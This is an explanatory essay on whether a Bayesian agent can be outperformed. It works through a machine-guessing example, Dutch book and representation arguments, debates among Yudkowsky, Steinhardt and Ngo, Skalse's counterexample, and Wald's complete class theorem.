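# Can a Bayesian Agent Be Beaten? Bayesian Decision Theory Tested by Reward

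## What is a Bayesian agent and what is it trying to maximise?

Bayesian decision theory is an account of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. The chooser should hold beliefs as probabilities, revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and pick the option with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. The mathematics of revision goes back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a joint theory of belief and choice in 1926, and the best-known version is in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954.

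A Bayesian agent is anyone or anything that chooses in this way. An ideal Bayesian agent also calculates exactly, instantly and without using any resources, which no real chooser does. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that the theory can serve as a standard for judging choices even if it is a poor guide to making them, since people who are bad at working out averages may do better with rules of thumb.

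Some defenders claim that the theory is more than reasonable. The essay *Beautiful Probability*, from Read the Sequences, concedes that the exact Bayesian calculation is often infeasible, but says that when someone can do it using all the available knowledge, "You will never find a statistical method that yields a better answer." One way to test this claim is to look for a decision problem on which Bayesian agents systematically earn less than a rival with the same information. Whether such a problem exists depends heavily on what "earn" means, and the word can refer to at least three different quantities.

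### A machine of unknown type

In a simple example, a machine is either type A or type B, each with probability one half. The agent cannot look inside the machine, but it sees a signal that reads "A" or "B" and matches the true type 80% of the time, whichever type that is. The agent then guesses the type. A correct guess earns a reward of 1, and a wrong guess earns 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the terms decision theorists use for the parts of such a problem. A state is a fact outside the agent's control that affects the result, here the machine's type. An act is something the agent can do, here guessing A or guessing B. The state and the act together determine the outcome. The payoff is what the agent receives in that outcome, such as a sum of money, and the utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. Payoff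 and utility can differ. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should not, although the average payoff is 10,000 for both. In the machine game, one unit of payoff counts as one unit of utility, so "reward" can mean either.

The sizes of the gaps between an agent's utilities matter, as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker thinks rain is 60% likely and assigns utility 5 to carrying an umbrella in any weather, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry without one. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it.

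The probabilities that the agent holds before it sees the signal are its prior, 0.5 for each type. The likelihood is the probability of the signal given a type: 0.8 for an "A" signal from a type A machine, 0.2 for an "A" signal from a type B machine. The posterior is the agent's probability for each type once it has seen the signal, and Bayes' theorem yields it. Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, writes the theorem for a hypothesis H and evidence E as

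P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

After an "A" signal, the numerator in Bayes' rule is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The denominator is the overall chance of an "A" signal, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The posterior probability of type A is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a more visual way to do the same calculation. We first list every combination of type and signal. Type A with signal "A" has probability 0.4, type A with "B" has 0.1, type B with "A" has 0.1, and type B with "B" has 0.4. When an "A" signal arrives, we cross out the two combinations with a "B" signal and scale up the other two, 0.4 and 0.1, until they sum to 1, which makes them 0.8 and 0.2. Philosophers call this procedure conditionalization. It keeps the remaining possibilities in the same ratio because the evidence fits each of them equally.

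An act's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. After an "A" signal, guessing A has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and guessing B has 0.2, so the agent guesses A. By symmetry, it guesses B after a "B" signal, and over both signals it is right 80% of the time.

A decision rule, or policy, assigns an act to every signal the agent might see. This game has four deterministic rules, and the table lists the average reward of each. In the last two columns, the average is weighted by a prior over the two types.

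| Decision rule | If the machine is A | If the machine is B | Prior for A is 0.5 | Prior for A is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Always guess A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Always guess B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Contradict the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Now suppose the agent's prior for type A is 0.9 and everything else stays the same. If a "B" signal arrives, the joint probability of type A and that signal is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the joint probability of type B and that signal is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The posterior for type A is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The agent's confidence in A has fallen from 0.9 to 0.69, but it still guesses A because one signal of this quality is too weak to change its guess. A second, independent "B" signal would change the guess to B, because the joint probabilities would become 0.036 and 0.064 and the posterior for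 A would drop to 0.36.

With a single signal, the agent with the 0.9 prior always guesses A. The signal has mutual information with the type, meaning it reduces the agent's uncertainty on average, but it doesn't raise the agent's expected reward. For the agent with the even prior, the same signal raises expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8.

In both cases the agent could have picked its rule from the table before any signal arrived and acted the same way. This holds generally in problems of this kind. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives the result that the rule with the best average under a prior is the one that works out the posterior for each observation and then picks the best act for that posterior.

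### Expected reward, reward in a state, long-run reward

By its own probabilities, the agent with the 0.9 prior did as well as anyone could. It expects 0.9, and no other rule in the table reaches that figure under its prior. This is true by construction, because a Bayesian agent picks the rule with the highest expectation under its own prior. Showing that a Bayesian agent has lost therefore requires a different measure.

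One such measure is reward in a particular state. If the machine is type B, the 0.9 agent earns 0 and a rival who follows the signal earns 0.8 on average. If it is type A, the agent earns 1 and the rival still earns 0.8. Van Rooyen, who counts losses instead of rewards, calls a rule's average losses in each state its risk profile, and the average of those losses under a prior its Bayesian risk. Comparing risk profiles often doesn't show which of two rules is better, because each may do better in a different state. But contradicting the signal earns less than following it in both states, so it is a dominated rule.

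Long-run average reward is different again. Put the 0.9 agent in front of a long line of machines, each prepared afresh, and never tell it whether its guesses were right. It guesses A every time. If nine machines in ten really are type A, it averages 0.9 a round and beats the rival who follows the signal. If only half of them are, it averages 0.5 while the rival still makes 0.8. The two draw level when four machines in five are type A. The agent's prior does not appear anywhere in this comparison, except as the reason why it keeps guessing A. (An agent that saw its results could learn the true proportion, so long as its prior left room for it.)

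People often defend maximising expected utility as a good long-run policy, an argument that rests on the weak law of large numbers. As the number of independent, identical trials grows, the probability that the average reward lies within any chosen margin of the expected value approaches 1. But this expected value depends on the process that produces the machines, and the agent's own expectation is only an estimate of it.

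The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises further objections to the long-run argument. People choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most. Trials may not be independent, since a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. Rewards don't always add up, since most people value ten prizes of a million dollars at less than ten times the value of one. And even an overwhelmingly probable result is not certain. These objections weaken the argument as a general foundation for the theory, but they matter much less when long-run reward is used to score agents in a game they actually play many times.

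Regret measures that score in hindsight, as the reward of the best option in some comparison class minus the reward the agent earned. Suppose that 55 of 100 machines turn out to be type A and that the signal is right on 80 of them. An agent that always guessed A earns 55. Its regret is 0 if the class contains only constant guesses, because always guessing B would have earned 45. If the class also includes following the signal, which would have earned 80, its regret is 25. The agent's guesses are the same in both cases, so a regret figure means little unless one knows the comparison class.

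### Why people accept the theory

The most famous argument for holding beliefs as probabilities is based on betting. Suppose an agent is 75% confident that the machine is type A and 30% confident that it is type B, a total of 105%. If it bets at prices that match its beliefs, it will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the type is A, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the type is B. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to get $100 back and loses $5 whichever type the machine is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these numbers to illustrate a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. By the Dutch book theorem, such a set exists for any agent whose betting prices break the probability axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved a converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices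 obey the axioms. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the underlying idea independently in the 1920s. De Finetti called beliefs that are safe from a Dutch book "coherent".

An agent can also be made to lose money for certain if its beliefs are coherent at each moment but it revises them by some rule other than conditionalization. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes three wagers, the last placed later than the other two, that together cost such an agent two cents in every case. The machine can be used to build a similar example. Suppose the agent starts from the even prior, and a bookmaker knows that after an "A" signal it will raise its probability for type A to 0.6 instead of the 0.8 that Bayes' theorem requires. Before the signal, the bookmaker sells the agent two tickets. The first costs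 $80 and pays $100 if the type is A, with a refund if the signal reads "B". The second costs $5 and pays $10 if the signal reads "A". The agent considers both prices fair at this point. If the signal reads "A", the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for $60, which the agent now considers fair, and the agent loses $15 overall. If the signal reads "B", the agent loses $5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises two objections to the argument from guaranteed loss. The first is that the agent loses only if somebody offers the bets and it accepts them, and it can always decline. The second, more serious objection is that incoherent prices can also guarantee a profit. If the agent in the first example had sold the two tickets at its own prices, it would have taken in $105, paid out $100 and made a certain $5. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this mirror image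 a "Czech Book". He also proposes a repair, on which the agent accepts favourable bets as well as fair ones, but incoherence can still be profitable in a given case. The theorem shows only that an incoherent agent is exposed to a certain kind of loss.

The other main argument starts from preferences instead of bets. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that ranks lotteries, which are options with known chances of various prizes. They required the ranking to cover every pair of lotteries and to be transitive, so that an agent that likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, likes C at least as well as A. They added continuity (some mixture of the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one) and independence (mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same chance, does not reverse their order). An agent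 meets these conditions if and only if one can assign utilities to the prizes so that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. If they find Bangkok exactly as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Independence is the contested condition. In a puzzle due to Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 66% chance of $2,400. When a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, the same people prefer the remaining 33% chance of $2,500 to the remaining 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities fits both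 choices, yet many people who make them see no mistake in doing so.

Savage removed the assumption that the chances are known. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state, and its probabilities are derived from that ranking. An agent that would rather stake a prize on "type A" than on "type B" shows that it thinks A more likely. Savage's central axiom, the sure-thing principle, lets the agent compare two acts while ignoring any states in which they have the same outcome. If the agent's preferences satisfy all his axioms, they can be represented as a ranking by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero point and unit. Critics reply that being able to describe an agent this way does not show that it has those beliefs and desires, and Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the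 Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems cannot serve as the theory's foundation. Cox's theorem, which does not rely on bets or preferences, shows that any numerical measure of uncertainty that satisfies certain consistency conditions must map onto probability.

All of these arguments concern coherence, the way an agent's beliefs and preferences fit together, and they don't determine how much reward a coherent agent earns. In the machine game, the agent whose confidence adds up to 105% still guesses the likelier type. If it otherwise follows the signal, it averages 0.8, the same as the coherent agent with the even prior, unless a bookmaker is there to exploit it. Priors of 0.9 and 0.1 for type A are equally coherent, but agents with these priors will earn very different amounts from the same line of machines. Bayesians disagree over whether anything beyond coherence limits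 the choice of prior. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require equal probabilities for possibilities that the agent has no reason to tell apart. On the subjective view, even a prior of exactly 0 for type B can be acceptable. No run of signals will raise that 0, so an agent with this prior will guess A every time and earn nothing from a line of type B machines.

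## What would count as beating a Bayesian agent?

In *Beautiful Probability*, a 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the exact Bayesian answer unbeatable. But he says a rival method can be more accurate if it uses knowledge that someone left out of the Bayesian calculation, perhaps without noticing. Once that knowledge goes into the prior, he says, the Bayesian answer will again be at least as accurate, though other methods may take less computation.

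Yudkowsky compares the exact calculation to a Carnot engine, the ideal engine of thermodynamics. Nobody can put one in a car, but no engine running between the same two temperatures is more efficient. Similarly, he says, a practical method works to the extent that it approximates the Bayesian calculation. Regularised linear regression, for example, fits a line to data while penalising large coefficients, which amounts to holding a bell-shaped prior over the coefficients. In a later essay, *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, he treats the standard as a fact about what is achievable, separate from any method for achieving it. A maze has a shortest path even if a walker with a poor memory would do best to keep one hand on the wall. Likewise, no way of revising beliefs has a higher expected score than Bayes' theorem, even when nobody can carry out the calculation.

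In a debate with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, Yudkowsky said what would count against the theory.

### The exchange with Steinhardt

Steinhardt's *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) defends methods that need no prior and are judged by how well they perform across the data they might be given. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that discrediting a theory of belief requires a case where its rules give the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. An agent is well calibrated if the things it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To change his mind, he would also want refutations of the main theorems in the theory's favour and an alternative that survives the same scrutiny.

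Yudkowsky did describe one criticism he would find forceful. If for every frequentist method there were a better Bayesian rule, but no realistic algorithm could find it, the rule's superiority would be unfair, like that of "buy the winning lottery ticket" over other financial plans. He did not think Steinhardt had shown this.

Steinhardt thinks coherence matters much less than reward. He imagines a programmer at a trading firm who is about to run code that would make thousands of dollars, when a colleague insists on adding checks that no subset of the trades loses money. Steinhardt thinks the programmer would do better to start on the next profitable program. He is also unimpressed by the complete class theorem, which says roughly that for any non-Bayesian rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well in every state. He says this makes Bayesian rules local optima, which can be far from the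 best rule overall. For example, no other rule dominates "Always guess B" in the machine game, but it earns nothing from type A machines. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* similarly points out that constant estimators, which give the same answer whatever the data, are admissible in many problems.

According to Steinhardt, a Bayesian agent is guaranteed to perform at least as well as any other method if the data came from its prior, but he thinks this assumption very rarely holds. He prefers guarantees about regret, which can hold however the data arise. For example, after a fairly small number of races, a gambler who sees other people's bets before placing his own can do almost as well as the best of those people, even if there are a billion of them and their results are correlated in complicated ways. This guarantee only compares the gambler with the other people, so it is worth little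 if they all bet badly.

The two men also disagreed about whether computing time should count. Steinhardt described a problem of recovering a long list of weights, nearly all of them zero, from a limited set of measurements. The exact Bayesian calculation is intractable, but a standard penalised regression recovers the weights with overwhelming probability. Yudkowsky replied that the regression had proved good at finding the best point on a Bayesian landscape, and that both of them agreed an unlimited Bayesian calculation would work. The example is a strong argument for running the regression, but it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's condition for a refutation, which assumes unlimited computing power.

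### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI safety and forecasting, raises a different problem in *Against strong bayesianism*. He imagines Blockhead, a machine named after the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of a lookup table. The table gives the best action for every sequence of inputs that could occur in the next million years. Blockhead would act perfectly, but studying it would teach us very little about reasoning, because it does none. Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian reasoner is similar. To be sure that its hypotheses include the truth, it would have to list and simulate every computable universe. He considers this a different kind of operation from thinking, one that happens to reach the same answers in the infinite limit.

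Ngo illustrates the difficulty with a fictional dialogue. Alice, trying to be more like an ideal Bayesian, proposes to consider every far-fetched hypothesis she can think of, to calculate her probabilities to many digits, and to stop making predictions in advance, since an ideal agent gains nothing from them. Bob, a Bayesian, has to appeal to common sense and human limits to talk her out of each plan. Ngo concludes that useful habits such as starting from base rates should be judged on their own merits.

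His later essay, *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, limits the theory to cases where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is true. Most scientific work goes into constructing them. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities, so if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit on how to unify quantum theory with gravity, physicists would have finished long ago.

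One reader of *Against strong bayesianism* replied with Yudkowsky's analogy that writing thermodynamic equations on the casing won't improve a car engine, but a good engine designer should still know about the Carnot limit. This seems right, but it leaves much of Ngo's objection unanswered, because a limit can be correct without explaining why a particular engine works. Ngo doesn't describe a problem on which the ideal agent earns less than a rival, and he grants that Blockhead gets the right answers. His objection is about what the standard explains, which comparing rewards can't settle.

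In a later dialogue, *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a Bayesian and a frequentist agreed that Bayesianism strictly applies only when computation is unlimited. The frequentist denied that it was the best approach even then, because he thought some states of belief do not fit any probability distribution.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare rewards, the two sides need rules that both would accept before seeing the result. One way to find these rules is to look for wins in the machine game that prove nothing and ask what is wrong with each.

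Suppose nine machines in ten are type A and only the rival knows this. The rival always guesses A and averages 0.9. The Bayesian agent starts from an even prior, follows the signal and averages 0.8. If told the proportion, the agent would also average 0.9, so the comparison is fair only if both have the same information. A rival that just follows the rule "always guess A" may know nothing about machines, but it still has an information advantage if whoever gave it the rule knew the proportion.

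The same condition applies to bookmakers. A bookmaker who has looked inside the machine can wait until the signal is "A" but the type is B, then offer an $80 ticket that pays $100 if the type is A. An agent that doesn't suspect this will lose $80 every time. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) avoid this problem in their betting problem by having an outsider put the money in the boxes. The seller never looks inside, so the seller knows no more about the contents than the buyer does.

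The agents must also have the same acts available. A rival who may open the machine will earn 1 every round, but that doesn't show that it chooses better among the acts both agents have. If one agent can toss a coin that its opponent cannot predict, the other agent must be able to do so too. This condition is contested in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills boxes according to its forecast of the agent's choice. Some philosophers say that the agents who leave with more money were given better options.

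A Bayesian agent can also appear to be beaten because it wasn't told about a deduction from its reward. Suppose that reading the signal reduces the reward by 0.35, but the agent with the even prior doesn't know this. It follows the signal and averages 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, while a rival that guesses blindly averages 0.5. If the agent had known about the deduction, it would not have read the signal, which raises its expected reward by only 0.3 before the deduction. A fair comparison must also deduct for computing time from both agents' rewards or from neither, even when the Bayesian agent is an ideal one and its rival is a real program.

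A game might also pay 1 to anyone who does not use Bayes' theorem and 0 to anyone who does, regardless of what they guess. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any decision theory earns less than some other theory in a problem that rewards agents for using that other theory. A fair comparison therefore needs payoffs that don't single out one kind of agent.

Finally, the win has to repeat. "Always guess A" beats following the signal whenever the machine is type A, but only by luck, since the same rule earns nothing when the machine is type B. A win can repeat across states, as when one rule dominates another, or across trials. Suppose again that nine machines in ten are type A, and that the Bayesian agent has the correct prior of 0.9. A rival who follows the signal will beat it on any one machine only if the machine is type B and the signal is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%.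 After 100 machines the rival will be about 10 points behind on average, and it will be ahead only about 2% of the time.

### A defeat of the theory or of the prior

The agent with the 0.9 prior is harder to excuse when the two types are in fact equally common. If it never learns its results, after 100 machines it will be about 30 points behind the rival who follows the signal. Both see the same signals, choose between the same two guesses and pay nothing, and the payoffs don't depend on who is guessing, so the rival's win satisfies all of the conditions.

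But a Bayesian agent with an even prior would have followed the signal too. Following the signal is the best rule for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8, so the rival behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent with a prior in that range. The loss is therefore better attributed to the losing agent's prior than to its being Bayesian. This case also fails Yudkowsky's test, because an agent that gives 90% probability to something that happens half the time does not have well-calibrated prior knowledge.

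This defence becomes too easy if the defender can choose the prior after seeing the results. In the machine game, every rule except contradicting the signal is best under some prior, so a defender could claim almost any winner as a Bayesian. Steinhardt complains that Bayesian theory doesn't specify which prior to choose in advance, while some frequentist methods do specify which rule to use. One such method, minimax, needs no prior and picks the rule with the best worst case, which in the machine game is following the signal. But if nine machines in ten really are type A, the minimax agent averages 0.8 when it could have averaged 0.9.

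Requiring good calibration isn't enough either. When the types are equally common, an agent that ignores the signal and always gives each type 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only half the time. A Bayesian agent would use the signal, so one could go further and require its prior to match the process that produces the machines. But then the agent has the highest true average by definition, so no example of this kind could count against the theory.

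A more useful standard lies between these. To defeat the theory, a rival would have to do better than every Bayesian agent whose prior was reasonable given the information available beforehand. The machine game contains no such rival, since nothing the agent knew favoured 0.9 over 0.5. The result is more awkward for a subjective Bayesian who permits every coherent prior, because the agent did everything that view requires and still lost steadily. The subjective Bayesian can correctly reply that coherence doesn't guarantee reward, but must then give up the claim that Bayesian agents do at least as well as their rivals in practice.

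### A problem that any theory fails

A game that pays people for rejecting a theory is obviously rigged. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a subtler construction in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does. The agent may take one of two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if the theory under attack, X, permits taking it, and contains $2,000 if X does not. The agent knows all of this.

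If X recommends the transparent box, the opaque one contains $2,000, so anyone who disobeys X gets $1,000 more than its followers. If X recommends the opaque box, that box is empty, so its followers get nothing and anyone who disobeys gets $1,000. If X permits either choice, the opaque box is also empty, and a rival who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of X and better than those who sometimes take the opaque one. Some rival therefore outperforms X whatever X recommends. Skalse notes that one can use the construction against a theory combined with a particular prior, so it applies to any specific Bayesian agent.

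Nobody needs to know which theory the person choosing believes in, because the boxes have the same contents for everyone, and a better choice is available to everyone. The rival theory Y has its own version of the problem, in which the contents depend on what Y permits. Adding an exception to X for this one case doesn't help, since a new version can be made for the amended theory too. Failing such a problem therefore refutes either every theory or none, and gives no reason to prefer Y to X.

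Skalse considers the reply that followers of X and Y are not facing the same problem. They see the same boxes, but if they know their own theories, they can predict their own choices and may assign different probabilities to the same events. One could require agents in a fair comparison to share all their probabilities, but this would exclude the boxes and some versions of Newcomb's problem. It would also mean that an agent with a bad prior could never lose to one with a good prior. For example, the loss of the agent with the 0.9 prior would not count, because that agent and a rival with an even prior disagree about the machines.

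Another reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other box. Skalse finds this plausible but uncomfortable. Followers of Y who take the $2,000 don't seem to be making a mistake, so the rational choice would have to depend on which theory a person already follows.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest looking for a different kind of failure, in which an agent loses money when it could have walked away. Followers of X never do this, because their worst outcome is leaving with nothing. A voluntary loss is also more worrying in practice, because whoever collects the money has a reason to set up the situation. But an agent can fail even this test because of a bad prior rather than a bad theory. If half the machines are type A, an agent with a 0.9 prior on type A will pay $90 for a ticket worth $100 if the machine is type A,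 and it will lose $40 on average.

### Can "fair" be defined?

If a problem counted as unfair whenever a Bayesian agent lost, nothing could refute the theory. Requiring that payoffs depend only on what agents do is too weak a test of fairness, because Skalse's boxes meet that requirement. Banning every problem whose set-up depends on how the agent chooses would rule out ordinary games against an opponent who has noticed the agent's habits.

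A more promising requirement is that the rules of the problem must not refer to any particular theory or prior. This rules out Skalse's boxes, because their contents depend on what X permits no matter who is choosing. It allows a predictor who forecasts whichever agent is about to choose, because the same rule applies to any agent. We can adopt this requirement without assuming that Bayesian agents win, because it doesn't refer to them.

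Even if a problem's rules refer to no theory, someone may have chosen the problem because a particular agent will get it wrong. Suppose the task is to guess the type of a single machine, and the machine is type B. It may have been picked because the agent with the 0.9 prior will guess wrong, but the machine would be identical if it had come up by chance. A fair test therefore also needs a way of selecting problems that does not depend on the agents' answers, such as drawing machines at random from a warehouse.

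To average results across different kinds of problems, a judge must decide how much each kind counts, and these weights act as a prior. Dominance and worst-case guarantees need no weights, but in most problems many rules are undominated, and worst-case guarantees favour cautious rules. We can therefore define fairness without assuming that Bayesian agents win, but the definition leaves open how to score them, which is much of what Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagree about.

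Several kinds of problem could still produce a real defeat under these conditions:

| Possible source | How a Bayesian agent might lose | What a critic would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite problems | Guarantees that hold for finitely many states or acts may fail when there are infinitely many | The loss does not come merely from taking a limit carelessly |
| Missing hypotheses | The prior gives no weight to the process that produces the observations | A rival does better without knowing that process in advance |
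| Too little exploration | The agent abandons an option before learning that it is the best one | A rival that explores more also earns more across a range of environments |
| Predictors | Someone forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly | The rival faces the same predictor under the same rules |
| Costs | Calculating or gathering information uses up more than it earns | Both agents pay for what they use |

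## Does any theorem guarantee that a Bayesian agent cannot be beaten?

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, guarantees this for problems with finitely many states, acts and signals, provided that "beaten" means dominated. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) shows that, under weak conditions, the rules with the best average under some prior form an "essentially complete" class. This means that for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it does at least as well in every state.

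Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a sharper version for finite problems. A decision rule is admissible if and only if it has the best average result under some prior that gives every state a positive probability. So an agent with such a prior never uses a dominated rule, and anyone who uses an admissible rule acts as some Bayesian agent would. Rougier assumes that the rules being compared take about the same resources to compute.

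The essay *Complete Class* presents theorems of this kind as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than Dutch book arguments. The theorems compare how much decision rules earn, and that comparison matters even without a bookmaker.

### The proof

Suppose an agent's prior gives every state a positive probability, and its rule has the highest average reward under that prior. Then no other rule can do at least as well in every state and better in one. Such a rule would have a higher average, because the state in which it does better has positive probability, but the agent's rule already has the highest average. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference*, uses the same argument when the states form a continuous range, with a rival that does better across a whole region of states.

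The other direction is easier to see in a picture. We can plot each rule in the machine game as a point, with its average reward from a type A machine on the horizontal axis and from a type B machine on the vertical axis. "Always guess A" is at (1, 0), "always guess B" at (0, 1), "follow the signal" at (0.8, 0.8) and "contradict the signal" at (0.2, 0.2).

An agent may also pick a rule at random. If it tosses a fair coin between "always guess A" and "follow the signal", it averages 0.9 from type A machines and 0.4 from type B machines, halfway between those rules' two points. The attainable points therefore fill the four-sided figure with the four rules as its corners. Mixtures have to be included because a mixture can dominate a rule that no single rule dominates. Suppose there is no signal, and the agent can guess A, guess B or take a sure 0.4. Neither guess dominates the sure 0.4, but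 tossing a fair coin between them averages 0.5 in both states.

One point dominates another if it is at least as far right and at least as high, and the two points differ. Following the signal dominates contradicting it. It also dominates tossing a coin to choose between "always guess A" and "always guess B", which is at (0.5, 0.5), although nothing dominates either of those two rules. The undominated points are those on the two upper-right edges of the figure, from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.8) and from there to (1, 0).

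Now let p be the agent's prior for type A, and let x and y be a rule's rewards from the two types. All points with the same expected reward c lie on the straight line

px + (1 − p)y = c.

Raising c slides this line up and to the right without changing its slope. The last attainable point it touches is the best rule under the prior. With an even prior, that point is (0.8, 0.8). The line gets steeper as p rises. At p = 0.8 it lies along the whole edge from (0.8, 0.8) to (1, 0), so following the signal, always guessing A, and any mixture of the two are equally good.

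| Decision rule | Expected reward | Priors for type A under which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess A | p | 0.8 to 1 |
| Follow the signal | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always guess B | 1 − p | 0 to 0.2 |
| Contradict the signal | 0.2 | None |

To prove the theorem in general, we start from an undominated point and look for a prior. The points at least as far right and at least as high as this one form a quadrant, which meets the attainable figure only at the point itself, since any other shared point would dominate it. Both shapes are convex, meaning that each contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Some straight line through the point therefore has the figure on one side and the quadrant on the other. This line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant, so we can write it as px + (1 − p)y = c with p between 0 and 1. No attainable point lies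 beyond the line, so our point has the highest expected reward under the prior p. With more than two states, a flat surface replaces the line.

If the line is vertical or horizontal, it gives one of the states a probability of zero. The point must then be a corner, and because the figure has only finitely many corners, we can tilt the line slightly around this one without touching any of the others, which gives both states a positive probability. Tilting can fail if there are infinitely many acts, because the figure may then have a rounded edge. Its rightmost point can be undominated but best only for an agent that is certain of type A.

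### What the theorem leaves open

People often shorten the theorem to "admissible if and only if Bayes". Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, a later version of the same lecture notes, says the short form holds for practical purposes, but it fails for an agent whose prior gives a state zero probability. Suppose that type A machines always give an "A" signal, while type B machines give "A" and "B" equally often. An agent that is certain of type A never expects a "B" signal, so its choice after one doesn't affect its expected reward. "Always guess A" is therefore one of its best rules. But following the signal does better, because both rules earn 1 from type A machines, while from type B machines following the signal earns 0.5 and always guessing A earns nothing. An agent that gave type B even a one-in-a-million chance would follow the signal, since a "B" signal would prove that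 the machine was type B.

An undominated rule can also do worse than a dominated one. If the machine in the original game is type A, the dominated rule "contradict the signal" earns 0.2, while the undominated rule "always guess B" earns nothing. Rougier points out that statisticians can use this to defend a rule they know is dominated, since they may not know which rule dominates it, though he advises against using this defence with a client.

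As Steinhardt objects, an undominated rule can still earn very little. A Bayesian agent's prior determines which undominated rule it follows, so a guarantee about results would require a reason to prefer one prior to another.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, limit what such a reason could be. Suppose three machines in a row are each type A or type B, and an agent sees the types of the first two and guesses the third. Whatever the first two are, one sequence continues with A and another with B, so every way of guessing is right in exactly four of the eight possible sequences. An agent that expects a run of type A machines to continue is right about AAA and wrong about AAB, and expecting the run to end reverses those results. Wolpert proved more generally that all learning methods have the same average error on unseen cases if every possible outcome for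 those cases counts equally.

Counting all sequences equally is itself a prior, and a strange one. After seeing a thousand type A machines in a row, an agent with this prior would still think the next one equally likely to be either type. Another agent might give equal weight to each possible number of type A machines among the three. After two type A machines, it would be 75% confident that the third is type A. The objective Bayesian advises treating possibilities alike when there is no reason to tell them apart. The first prior does this for sequences and the second for numbers of type A machines, so the advice doesn't settle which prior to use.

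The no-free-lunch theorems show that anyone who argues for one prior over another must assume something about which worlds are likely. The same applies to methods without a prior, which also do well on some sequences only by doing badly on others. The theorems don't show that all priors earn the same reward in the actual world, where some sequences may be much more common than others. Contradicting the signal is still a bad rule in the machine game, because the game specifies how accurate the signal is in every state.

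### From finite to infinite problems

An unknown length or temperature can take infinitely many values, so many ordinary statistical problems are not finite. *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) proves a version of Wald's theorem that covers some of them. It requires the set of states to be compact, which for a single number could mean a limited range that includes its endpoints. A rule's average loss must also change continuously with the state, and the set of attainable losses must include its lower boundary. When these conditions fail, an undominated rule may be only a limit of Bayesian rules, or may be best only under weights that add up to infinity. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi note that the theorem doesn't give a practical test, because nobody can check a rule against every possible prior.

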